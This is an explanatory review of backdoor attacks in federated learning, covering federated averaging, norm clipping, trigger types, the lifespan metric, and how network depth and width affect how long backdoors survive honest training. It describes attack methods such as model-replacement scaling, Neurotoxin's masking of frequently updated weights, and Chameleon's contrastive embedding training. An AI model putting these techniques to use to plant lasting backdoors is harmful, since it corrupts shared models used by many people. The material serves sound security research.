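# How network architecture affects the persistence of backdoor attacks in federated learning

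## Federated training, backdoors and the measurement of persistence

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on many separate devices, such as phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri assistant among the products that use it.

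An attacker who controls some of the participating devices can train a backdoor into the shared model, a hidden behaviour that produces an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might classify ordinary photographs correctly but label every green car a bird. After the attacker drops out, the honest devices keep training the model and the backdoor usually fades, sometimes within a dozen rounds of training and sometimes only after a thousand. How long this takes depends partly on the network's architecture. Measuring the effect of architecture requires an exact description of the training procedure and an exact criterion for whether the backdoor is still present.

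### One round of federated averaging

A central server holds the current global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights), written wₜ for round t. At the start of the round the server picks a random subset of the devices and sends each one a copy. Device k trains its copy on its own nₖ examples, usually for a few passes, by ordinary gradient descent. It then sends back an update Δₖ, the difference between the copy after training and the model it received. The server adds a weighted average of these updates to the global model:

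wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

The sum runs over the chosen devices, and n is the total number of examples they hold. If the server chooses two devices, one with 100 images and the other with 300, their updates have weights of one quarter and three quarters. In the next round, the server draws a new subset of devices and repeats the process.

Research on backdoors often weights every update equally, rather than by the size of the device's dataset. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, that a malicious device could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. A typical experiment simulates 100 devices on one machine and picks ten per round. The images often come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Experimenters distribute them unevenly so that each device holds a different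 mix, as real users' devices would.

The training data never leave the devices, so the server cannot check whether someone has mislabelled them. It receives only Δₖ, millions of numbers with no record of how the device produced them. Many systems hide even Δₖ through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the combined update of all the chosen devices. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that individual updates leak information about the data behind them, so inspecting them would defeat the purpose of the design. Dao and colleagues, however, assume a server that can see each device's update, which many of the defences they test require.

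### The attacker and norm clipping

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out the threat model that most later work adopts. The attacker fully controls one or a few devices, such as phones infected with malware. He or she chooses the training data and procedure on those devices, can alter the resulting weights before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round, but cannot change how the server combines updates or how honest devices train. The attacker wants a global model that stays accurate on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, ideally for many rounds after the attack.

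The attacker usually takes part in training only briefly. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), who introduced the Neurotoxin attack, consider an attacker who controls fewer than 1% of the devices and gets one of them into each round for a fixed number of rounds, called the attack window. Their shortest window is 40 rounds, because the simplest attack they tested needed that many to plant all of its triggers completely. Dai and Li (2023), who introduced the Chameleon attack, use windows of 40 rounds for some triggers and 230 for others. Dao and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, with 10% of all devices and a window of 300 rounds.

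If ten devices take part in a round and are weighted equally, each device's update makes up a tenth of the average. An attacker can cancel this dilution by multiplying its update by about ten before sending it. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the new global model is nearly identical to the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. They found that one device using it in one round was enough to make the backdoor work on every triggered input.

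An inflated update is also unusually long, in the sense of its Euclidean norm ‖Δₖ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, studied a defence that exploits this. In norm clipping the server sets a bound M and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

Δₖ → Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

With a bound of M = 3, an update of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 2 is unchanged. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with a small five-layer network and an attacker present in every round. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 suppressed the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 failed to suppress it. Clipping is awkward to combine with secure aggregation because the server would need proof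 that an update is short without seeing it. Sun and colleagues noted that such cryptographic proofs existed but that efficient versions were still a research problem.

Zhang and colleagues used clipping in all their experiments, at the tightest bound that did not disturb training, and Dai and Li used it throughout their main comparisons. They therefore mostly measured the lifespans of backdoors that an attacker built up through many small updates. A backdoor inserted through one large replacement might behave differently.

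### Three kinds of trigger

A pixel-pattern trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to an image. *BadNets* (2017) describes a traffic-sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note was added to them.

A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself rather than an edit to the digital image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use cars with racing stripes, which their backdoored classifier labels as birds. Because the image needs no editing, the misclassification can happen to users who have never heard of the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also count features that the attacker brings into the scene, such as a special hat, so the trigger doesn't have to occur naturally.

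Edge-case triggers are rare inputs from the tail of the data. For example, in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. A set of examples counts as edge-case if every input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p under the ordinary data distribution, for some small p above zero. The paper excludes p = 0 because a defender can more easily spot inputs that never occur in ordinary data. Like semantic triggers, edge-case images need no editing, so the two categories overlap, but edge-case images are rarer. Some honest devices will probably hold correctly labelled images of green cars, but hardly any will hold images of Southwest planes, so honest training has few chances to correct the wrong label.

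### The networks

Most of the image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. The next layer does the same to the resulting maps. Depth is the number of successive layers that have weights.

The simplest design is a stack in which each layer feeds only the next. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the VGG networks this way, using 3×3 filters in every convolutional layer. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers and VGG19 has 16, and both have three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The versions for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, have 138 and 144 million parameters respectively. Most of these are in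 the fully connected layers, the first of which has about 103 million weights because it connects 7 × 7 × 512 inputs to 4,096 outputs.

For CIFAR-10 images, which measure only 32 × 32 pixels, researchers usually remove VGG's large fully connected layers. The VGG16 in *Towards Generalized Entropic Sparsification for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) has 14.7 million parameters, of which 5,130 are in its single fully connected layer. It is still called VGG16, although it has 14 layers with weights. *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (2021) reports about 20 million parameters for VGG19 on the same images.

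Stacking more plain layers eventually stops helping. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper one made more errors (28.5% against 27.9%), even though it could in principle have copied the shallower one and left its extra layers idle. Their remedy was the residual block:

y = x + F(x)

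x is the input to the block, and F is two convolutional layers with a simple nonlinearity between them. The residual connection, or skip connection, carries x around F and adds it to F's output. If the block's layers aren't useful, training can push F towards zero so that x passes through unchanged. With these connections, the 34-layer network became more accurate than the 18-layer one, with an error of 25.0% against 27.9%. The basic connection has no weights, so an experimenter can add or remove it without changing depth, width or parameter count.

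ResNet18 consists of an initial convolution, eight two-layer blocks and a final fully connected layer, and ResNet34 has sixteen blocks instead of eight. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes the usual adaptation for small images, which shrinks the first layer's filters from 7×7 to 3×3 and removes an early step that reduces resolution. This barely changes the number of parameters. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) gives 11.2 million parameters for a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, and *FreezeNet* (2020) gives 21.4 million for a ResNet34 with 200 output classes. The ImageNet figures below come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, a reference page for the software library PyTorch.

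| Network | Layers with weights | Residual connections | Parameters, ImageNet version | Parameters, small-image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16 (14 in the small-image version) | no | 138.4 million | 14.7 million |
| VGG19 | 19 | no | 143.7 million | about 20 million |
| ResNet18 | 18 | yes | 11.7 million | 11.2 million |
| ResNet34 | 34 | yes | 21.8 million | 21.4 million |

In the ImageNet column, VGG16 has twelve times as many parameters as ResNet18, but the ratio is about 1.3 in the versions that backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 are likely to use. ResNet34 has nearly twice the depth and twice the parameters of ResNet18, so either could explain a difference in backdoor lifespan between the two. A deeper network can also have far fewer parameters. ResNet20, a slim design for CIFAR-10, has two more layers than ResNet18 but only 0.27 million parameters, about one fortieth as many.

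Three other families appear less often. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, splits each convolution into steps that need less computation, and its ImageNet version has 3.5 million parameters. DenseNet gives each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, concatenating them instead of adding them, and its 121-layer version has 8.0 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares them all with one another instead of sliding filters across the image. The common ViT-B/16 version has 86.6 million parameters.

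### Lifespan

Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. Some papers call it the attack success rate. Main-task accuracy is the ordinary kind, on inputs without a trigger. After the attacker leaves, backdoor accuracy traces a curve over the rounds, and researchers condense that curve into one number, the lifespan. In the form that Dai and Li use,

L(γ) = max{t : backdoor accuracy at round t exceeds γ} − t₀

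where t₀ is the round in which the attacker finishes and γ is a chosen threshold, most often 50%.

Take an invented case in which the attacker leaves after round 200, so t₀ = 200, and backdoor accuracy then runs as follows.

| Round | 201 | 202 | 203 | 204 | 205 | 206 | 207 | 208 | 209 | 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor accuracy | 90% | 71% | 56% | 46% | 58% | 52% | 39% | 42% | 30% | 18% |

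Suppose it stays below 18% from then on. The last round above 50% is 206, so L(50%) = 6. Using the first round below 50%, which is 204, would give 4 instead. At a threshold of 40%, the two methods give 8 and 7, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the lifespan measure, define it in words as the first round in which accuracy drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which accuracy is above it. If accuracy only falls, the two differ by one round. But a different random set of devices trains the model each round, so accuracy will probably fluctuate, and one late spike could add a hundred rounds to the lifespan given by the formula without changing the one defined in words. Dai and Li follow the formula, as do Lachnit and Karame.

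The threshold matters less when backdoor accuracy falls steeply. Dai and Li planted a backdoor in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using cars in front of vertically striped walls as the trigger, and it had a lifespan of 1,106 rounds at a 50% threshold and 1,120 at 40%. The length of the experiment can matter much more. Dao and colleagues train for 300 rounds after the attack, while Lachnit and Karame continue for 4,000. In the shorter experiment, the lifespan of Dai and Li's backdoor could be recorded only as "at least 300" rounds.

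### Planting a backdoor and making it last

Papers on this subject often conflate how easily an attacker plants a backdoor, how well it withstands the server's defences while the attacker is still active, and how long it lasts afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' simplest attack needed 40 rounds, which is a measure of how easily the backdoor is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measure planting when they count an attack as a success if backdoor accuracy is high for even one round. Sun and colleagues' clipping experiments, in which the attacker keeps coming back, test resistance to a defence. Lifespan is counted only from t₀, and a backdoor that never rose above the threshold has no lifespan. Dai and Li mark such failures with a dash in their results, which is better than a zero because a zero would suggest that the backdoor took hold and vanished at once.

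Lachnit and Karame report backdoor accuracy during the attack, backdoor accuracy after it and the 50% lifespan separately, and the three can change by very different amounts. In one experiment, they raised the honest devices' learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.05 to 0.5. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the devices malicious for 200 rounds, and used the A3FL attack, which tunes its pixel pattern to the model as training proceeds. The highest backdoor accuracy during the attack fell by only 4.3 percentage points, but accuracy after the attack fell by 27.6 points and the lifespan by 87%. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that the learning rate hardly matters. A comparison of architectures can mislead in the same way, because a network that learns a backdoor quickly may also lose it quickly.

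Much of the published evidence cannot be used to measure a backdoor's lifespan. Lachnit and Karame tabulated the set-ups of fifteen attack papers. In six of them, including Wang and colleagues' paper on edge-case attacks, the attacker keeps taking part until training ends, so there is no t₀ from which to count.

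## Why a backdoor fades after the attacker leaves

Ordinary training on honest devices erases a backdoor because their data rarely includes the trigger. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier task when it continues training without that task's data. Some researchers attribute the fading to the weights that honest updates overwrite, and others to the images used to compute those updates.

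### Conflict in the weights

Zhang and colleagues start with a toy case in which the attacker's model differs from the global model in a single weight, wᵢ, which the attacker has set to a positive value that the backdoor depends on. After the attacker leaves, an honest device may send an update that lowers wᵢ. If the ordinary task also uses this weight, that can happen in any round, so the attacker's value is less likely to remain after each round.

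If honest training erases the weight in the toy case with probability p in each round, the backdoor survives T rounds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 5%, that probability drops below one half after 14 rounds, and with p = 0.5%, after 139. Real backdoors depend on many weights and weaken gradually, but they still last much longer when the attacker uses weights that honest devices rarely change.

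If honest updates are concentrated in a few coordinates, they barely change the other weights. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a few "heavy hitter" coordinates account for most of a gradient's length. In a hypothetical update with 1,000 coordinates, where ten equal 1 and the rest equal 0.01, the ten large ones make up 99% of the squared length. An attacker who builds the backdoor from the other 990 weights therefore avoids nearly all of the change from honest updates.

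One of their experiments fits this account well. They attacked a small recurrent network that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, using both an ordinary attack and Neurotoxin, which avoids the heavy hitters. The ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 17 rounds, and Neurotoxin's had one of 70. When the server added slight random noise to all the weights, the lifespans fell to 13 and 41 rounds. Neurotoxin lost proportionally more, as expected if its backdoor was stored in weights that had changed little until then.

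They also measured how sharply the error on backdoored inputs curves around the attacked model. Where the curvature is high, a small shift in the weights raises this error a lot. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and the Hessian's trace gives the sum over all directions. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, both were largest for the ordinary attack and smaller for Neurotoxin, whose backdoor also lasted longer. Lower curvature has been linked to less forgetting outside backdoor research too. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, after further training on program code, language models of 20 to 150 million parameters pretrained with a method that seeks out flat regions had forgotten 80% less than conventionally pretrained ones that had learned the code equally well.

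### Conflict between images

Dai and Li examine which honest images weaken a backdoor. They call honest images with the same true class as the poisoned images interferers, and honest images of the attacker's target class facilitators. If the attacker wants green cars labelled as birds, cars of other colours are interferers and birds are facilitators. A green car looks much like a red one, so the network gives them similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that the final layer receives). When an honest device trains on red cars, it therefore also pushes green cars back towards "car". Training on birds strengthens the features and the output that the backdoor uses.

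The experiment used CIFAR-10, with seven poisoned photographs of cars in front of vertically striped walls, which the attacker labelled as birds. The attacker replaced the whole global model at round 3,000, so honest training began from exactly the attacker's model. Neither gradual insertion of the backdoor nor a server defence could therefore affect the result.

In one experiment, Dai and Li varied the share of poisoned images in the attacker's training batches of 64 and filled the rest with ordinary images. A larger share lowered the backdoor's average accuracy and shortened its lifespan, even though the attacker was training harder on the backdoor. Dai and Li explain that a model which sees few ordinary cars during the attack never learns what distinguishes them from the cars in front of striped walls. The next update from an honest device with images of cars then directly counteracts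 the backdoor.

In the other experiment, they kept seven poisoned images in each batch and removed different images from the honest devices' data after the attack. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed interferers and faded sooner when they removed facilitators. Removing other images made almost no difference. They published these results as curves, without a table of lifespans.

The other classes have almost no effect, which is the most informative result because their images also change the weights. Weight changes that come from cars evidently harm the backdoor more than weight changes in general. But the experiment doesn't show that visual similarity is the reason. Removing every car also removes all training that favours the answer "car", and a network that no longer sees a class tends to stop predicting it. Removing only the cars that most resemble the poisoned ones would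 separate these explanations.

Dai and Li interpret their results as showing that semantic backdoors last longer in CIFAR-100 than in CIFAR-10, and they also use interferers to explain this. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, so each class makes up a smaller share of the data and honest devices hold fewer interferers. The lifespans support this only weakly. With the ordinary attack, two CIFAR-100 backdoors lasted 133 and 170 rounds, while three in CIFAR-10 lasted 70, 74 and 205. The triggers and attack windows also differed between the datasets, with shorter windows for CIFAR-100.

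The two accounts are compatible because interferers can only erase a backdoor by changing weights. The image account identifies which honest data produce the updates that damage the backdoor, and the weight account describes where in the network those updates fall.

### How four attacks try to outlast honest training

The plain baseline mixes poisoned and ordinary images and trains the attacker's copy of the model on both. It looks for weights θ that minimise

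L_b(θ) + L_c(θ)

where L_b is the error on the poisoned images, measured against the attacker's label, and L_c is the error on clean ones. The attacker then scales the update to the largest size that the server allows. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, call this objective greedy because it considers only the current round. It assumes nothing about the network, and its only protection against fading comes from any interferers among the clean images.

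Neurotoxin adds a step in which the attacker uses the previous round's honest update to predict the next one, finds the k% of coordinates with the largest values, and sets its own gradient to zero there. This works only for small k. Zhang and colleagues found that masking more weights eventually shortened the backdoor's lifespan, because the backdoor became too hard to learn with the remaining weights. The method assumes that honest updates are concentrated on a small share of the weights, that this set of weights stays roughly the same for as long as the backdoor is supposed to last, and that the network can learn the backdoor with its other weights.

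An attacker the server selects only occasionally has usually missed the previous round's update. Wen and colleagues therefore estimated the heavy hitters from the attacker's own clean data when they tested Neurotoxin in this setting. Neurotoxin's backdoor still outlasted the baseline's but was slow to plant.

Their own attack, Anticipate, simulates the honest rounds that will follow. Starting from a candidate malicious update, the attacker averages in some imitation honest updates, computes the resulting global model, and repeats this for k steps. The attacker then adjusts the candidate to minimise

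Σᵢ [L_b(θᵢ) + L_c(θᵢ)], for i = 1 to k

where θᵢ is the simulated global model after i steps. The attacker cannot see other devices' data, so the imitation updates come from samples of its own. It must also know the architecture, the number of local training steps and the learning rate, but every participating device receives these anyway.

Wen and colleagues tested Anticipate on CIFAR-10, using a pixel pattern as the trigger. Their model was a ResNet18 in which they replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch, with a variant that does not depend on the batch. The attacker took part in 100 random rounds out of the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. After the last attack, backdoor accuracy averaged 73.8%, against 47.6% for the baseline. Simulating more steps planted the backdoor faster but did not always make it last longer.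 Backdoor accuracy at the end of training was highest with nine steps and lower with eleven. The advantage over the baseline also depends on the task. When Dai and Li used green cars as the trigger on a ResNet18, Anticipate's backdoor lasted 20 rounds and the baseline's lasted 74.

Because Anticipate runs the actual network, its forecast reflects the architecture. But it simulates only a few steps ahead, so a property of the network that matters after several hundred rounds may have little effect on the forecast.

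Chameleon, Dai and Li's attack, works on the embedding. The attacker treats everything before the final layer as an encoder and trains it by supervised contrastive learning, which draws images with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. For two images i and s with the same label, the loss is

ℓ(i, s) = −log [exp(zᵢ · zₛ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)]

where z is an image's embedding, scaled to length one, a runs over all the other images, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the two embeddings become more alike relative to the others. The poisoned cars carry the label "bird", so training moves them towards the real birds and away from the real cars. An additional weight strengthens the pull for images with the attacker's target label. The attacker then freezes the encoder and trains only the final layer, in the ordinary way. The freeze applies only to the attacker's own training,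 and honest devices later change the encoder as well.

Chameleon relies on the encoder being able to distinguish poisoned images from interferers. It also needs examples of both interferers and facilitators. Dai and Li suggest the attacker could collect these separately if its device lacks them.

Some researchers argue that forgetting will eventually erase any backdoor, however strong the attacker is. Newer attacks at least delay this. *SPA* (2025), which places the backdoor's features among those of the target class, reports backdoor accuracy above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports stable accuracy for over 1,000 honest rounds on CIFAR-10 by separating the backdoor from the main task.

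### Where architecture can enter

Suppose the attacker leaves the weights w near a minimum of the backdoor error L_b, and honest training then shifts them by δ. The slope is close to zero at a minimum, so for small shifts a Taylor expansion gives

L_b(w + δ) − L_b(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ ≤ ½ λ‖δ‖²

where H is the Hessian of the backdoor error and λ its top eigenvalue. A shift twice as long can do four times the damage, but a shift in a direction where the backdoor error is flat does none. A network's architecture can affect both the length and the direction of the shift.

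How long a backdoor lasts depends on how far honest training moves the weights it shares with the main task. The honest devices' learning rate affects this distance. The network's depth and width may also affect it, because they change the size of the gradients that reach each layer.

Architecture can also change how concentrated honest clients' gradients are. If the gradients fall mostly on a small part of the network, an attacker can choose from many weights that honest clients barely update, and even an ordinary attack may use some of them by chance. When the gradients are spread evenly, the weights that Neurotoxin's mask excludes account for only a small share of the honest updates, so the attack loses most of its advantage.

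Honest training on interferers weakens the backdoor when the network represents them and the poisoned images by the same features. Dai and Li suggest that deeper networks are better at giving the two groups distinct embeddings, and use this to explain why, in one case, a backdoor lasted longer in the deeper of two networks. They did not measure the embeddings. Greater depth could also have the opposite effect, because a network that is better at recognising cars may group all cars more tightly, including those with the trigger.

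### Width and depth in continual learning

Continual learning experiments measure more directly how architecture affects forgetting. Researchers train a network on a sequence of tasks and record how far accuracy on each task has fallen from its peak by the end. The mean of these drops, in percentage points, is called average forgetting. The experiments use ordinary tasks rather than backdoors, and each task often has its own classes and a separate final layer. In federated learning, honest clients continue training on one task, and their training contradicts the backdoor through the same final layer. The continual learning results are therefore better evidence about how far shared weights move than about the effect of conflicting labels on similar images.

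In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) varied width and depth separately. They trained a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks of five classes each, with five passes over each task. Making the layers eight times wider reduced average forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points, and the network learned new tasks slightly better. In fully connected networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, widening the layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points.

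Extra depth did not reduce forgetting, even at a similar parameter count. Forgetting was 29.4 points in a ten-layer residual network with 3.72 million parameters and 36.2 points in a narrower 28-layer one with 3.58 million, so capacity alone cannot explain the benefit of width.

To explain it, Mirzadeh and colleagues consider one training step of size η on a new task. It raises the error on the old task by approximately

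−η ⟨∇L_old, ∇L_new⟩

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. In wider networks the gradients of different tasks were closer to right angles, more of their entries were near zero, and the weights moved a shorter relative distance from the first task's solution. If the same holds for federated training, width should help a backdoor persist and also leave Neurotoxin more quiet weights to use.

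One proposed explanation for the effect of depth is that gradients can grow as they travel backwards through the layers. Each layer can amplify the gradient by up to the largest singular value of its weight matrix. If that value is 1.2, six extra layers can triple the gradient that reaches the first layer. In experiments with fully connected networks, the first layer's gradient was almost three times as large with eight layers as with two by the fifth task. The calculation gives only an upper limit and leaves out normalisation layers, so it may not apply to a ResNet.

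In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues compared complete network designs on the same 20 tasks, with ten passes over each task's data. They tuned the training settings separately for each network and averaged the results of five runs.

| Network | Parameters | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 8.7 |
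| The same with residual connections | 2.4 million | 8.9 |
| Plain, 6 convolutional layers | 5.4 million | 12.4 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 36.8 |
| ResNet18 without global average pooling | 11.9 million | 11.2 |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 million | 39.9 |
| ResNet50 | 23.6 million | 9.5 |
| ResNet101 | 42.6 million | 9.2 |

ResNet18 forgot four times as much as the small plain network, but most of the gap disappeared when Mirzadeh and colleagues removed its global average pooling, a step that shrinks each feature map to a single number before the final layer. They attribute this to width, because pooling leaves the final layer with far fewer inputs. When they added pooling to a plain network but gave it enough extra channels to restore those inputs, forgetting did not rise. Residual connections are probably not the cause, since adding them to the plain network changed forgetting by only 0.2 points,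 and in a version twice as wide they reduced it from 8.0 to 6.8.

ResNet18 and ResNet34 differ by about three points, with standard deviations across runs of 1.1 and 2.3, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of depth. ResNet50 and ResNet101 seem far better, which Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute to their being four times as wide. But on ImageNet divided into ten tasks, ResNet34, ResNet50 and ResNet101 all forgot between 17 and 19 points, so a ranking of architectures on one dataset evidently may not hold on another.

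The benefit of width also depends on how the network trains. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that the benefit disappeared with longer training. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, explain this by distinguishing lazy training, in which a network's internal features hardly change, from rich training, in which they change substantially. With the usual scaling of weights and learning rates, wider networks are lazier and forget less. When the scaling instead kept the amount of feature change constant, extra width did not reduce forgetting. Longer training makes features change more, which would remove the wide networks' initial advantage.

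Theoretical work also finds that the gain from width is limited. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (Guha and Lakshman, 2024) starts from the observation that wider networks move less during training. It proves that forgetting decreases with width, but that each further increase in width helps less. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that width helps in the lazy regime when training stops early.

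Graldi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to depth. Extra layers normally make features change more, which increases forgetting. In preliminary experiments, depth did not affect forgetting when the network was scaled to hold feature change constant. They also found that features change less when successive tasks are similar. Honest federated training continues the same main task, so it may be lazier than the continual-learning experiments, which would favour wide networks. But it can also run for thousands of rounds, long enough for a small advantage in each round to disappear.

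### Total size and pretraining

Whether larger networks forget less seems to depend on whether they were pretrained. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained networks on about 14 million images, then trained them on five CIFAR-10 classes, and finally on the other five. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Pretrained ResNets also forgot less as they grew, but ResNets trained from scratch showed no clear gain from size.

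Larger pretrained networks also had less overlap between the embeddings of different classes. That might protect an old task from a new one, but it does not necessarily protect a backdoor. A green car and a red car belong to the same true class, so a network can separate cars from birds perfectly and still represent the two cars alike.

A small set of examples that a network is trained on briefly and then never again is a closer analogue to a planted backdoor. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) injected such examples into the training of ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. All four networks forgot examples of medium difficulty at about the same speed, and only the 101-layer network retained difficult ones for longer. The paper suggests that even the smallest network may have had more capacity than it needed.

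Research on language models gives further reason for caution about size. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off between keeping them and learning a new task from examples. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting as the rise in a model's prediction error and found that it fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of information) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the largest models had received much less new training text per parameter, and the forgetting returned when training was extended. Comparisons of backdoor lifespan in federated learning can mislead in the same way. If the same number of honest rounds changes a large network less than a small one, the large network's backdoor will last more rounds even if that network is no better at retaining it.

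## How depth changes backdoor lifespan

Dai and Li ran the most direct test of depth. They planted the same backdoor in a shallower and a deeper network of the same design, comparing ResNet18 with ResNet34 and VGG16 with VGG19. Most of the backdoors disappeared sooner from the deeper network, but how much sooner varied greatly between attacks, and the backdoor with one trigger lasted longer there.

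### The two comparisons

Each experiment simulated 100 devices, and the server picked ten at random in every round. Dai and Li divided the images unevenly among the devices, using proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9 (lower values make the devices' data less alike). The server used norm clipping. The attacker controlled one device per round, starting at round 1,800.

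In the ResNet comparison, the attacker spent 230 rounds training the network to label CIFAR-10 cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds. In the VGG comparison, the attacker had 150 rounds to train the network to label CIFAR-100 bicycles against black backgrounds as castles. Dai and Li also used different thresholds, reporting 40% lifespans for the ResNets and 50% lifespans for the VGGs.

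| Attack | ResNet18 (40%) | ResNet34 (40%) | Share kept | VGG16 (50%) | VGG19 (50%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 215 | 13 | 6% | not given | not given | – |
| Neurotoxin | 221 | 7 | 3% | 530 | 489 | 92% |
| Anticipate | not given | 355 | – | 237 | 26 | 11% |
| Chameleon | 1,120 | 567 | 51% | 2,050 | 731 | 36% |

The baseline and Neurotoxin backdoors survived for more than 200 rounds in ResNet18 but for no more than 13 in ResNet34. If the baseline's backdoor accuracy decayed exponentially from the same starting level in both networks, it would have to decay about 17 times as fast in ResNet34. In continual-learning experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, ResNet34 forgot only about three percentage points more than ResNet18. It is therefore unlikely that deeper ResNets generally forgetting more explains the whole drop in lifespan.

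The proportion of lifespan lost per extra layer also varied. ResNet34 has 16 more layers than ResNet18, and VGG19 has three more than VGG16. Spread evenly over the added layers, Neurotoxin's loss is about 19% per layer in the ResNets and 3% in the VGGs. The order is reversed for Chameleon, which loses about 4% per layer in the ResNets and 29% in the VGGs. The ResNet and VGG comparisons also differ in dataset, trigger, attack window and threshold, so the network family may not have caused the reversal.

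The baseline and Neurotoxin backdoors faded quickly in the deeper ResNets, as Dai and Li say of attacks earlier than Chameleon. In the VGGs, however, Neurotoxin kept 92% of its lifespan as depth increased, while Chameleon kept only 36%. The VGG result does not fit Dai and Li's conclusion that Chameleon is less sensitive to architecture than earlier attacks.

Anticipate doesn't fit the conclusion well either. Its backdoor lasted 355 rounds in ResNet34 at the 40% threshold. The only ResNet18 figure is for the 50% threshold, where the backdoor lasted 283 rounds with the striped-wall trigger. The other three attacks lasted between 5 and 14 rounds longer at 40% than at 50%. If the same was true of Anticipate, its backdoor lasted nearly 300 rounds in ResNet18 at 40%, so it lasted somewhat longer in the deeper network. Dai and Li leave Anticipate out when they discuss the effect of depth.

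Chameleon's backdoor lasted longest in all four networks, but its lead was much smaller in the deeper network of each family. It lasted 3.9 times as long as the runner-up's in VGG16 and 1.5 times as long in VGG19. The ratio was also 3.9 in ResNet18, based on the 50% lifespans, and 1.6 in ResNet34.

Chameleon's lifespan of 2,050 rounds in VGG16 may be an underestimate. The attacker left at about round 1,950, so this lifespan ends at round 4,000. Such a round number suggests that the experiment stopped there with backdoor accuracy still above 50%. If so, Chameleon's lifespan in VGG19 was less than 36% of its true lifespan in VGG16.

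### Which trigger the ResNet34 figures belong to

Dai and Li attribute the ResNet34 results to the striped-wall trigger in the main text and a figure caption, but to the "racing car" (a car with racing stripes) in an appendix table that gives the same lifespans.

The ResNet18 figures are clearly for the striped-wall trigger. At the 40% threshold they are 215, 221 and 1,120 rounds, just above the striped-wall lifespans of 205, 216 and 1,106 rounds at the 50% threshold. If the appendix table is right about ResNet34, the comparison above uses a different trigger for each network, and the paper reports no striped-wall lifespans for ResNet34.

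The racing-stripes lifespans in ResNet18 show how much depends on the label.

| Attack | ResNet18, striped walls (50%) | ResNet18, racing stripes (50%) | ResNet34, trigger uncertain (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 205 | 70 | 13 |
| Neurotoxin | 216 | 40 | 7 |
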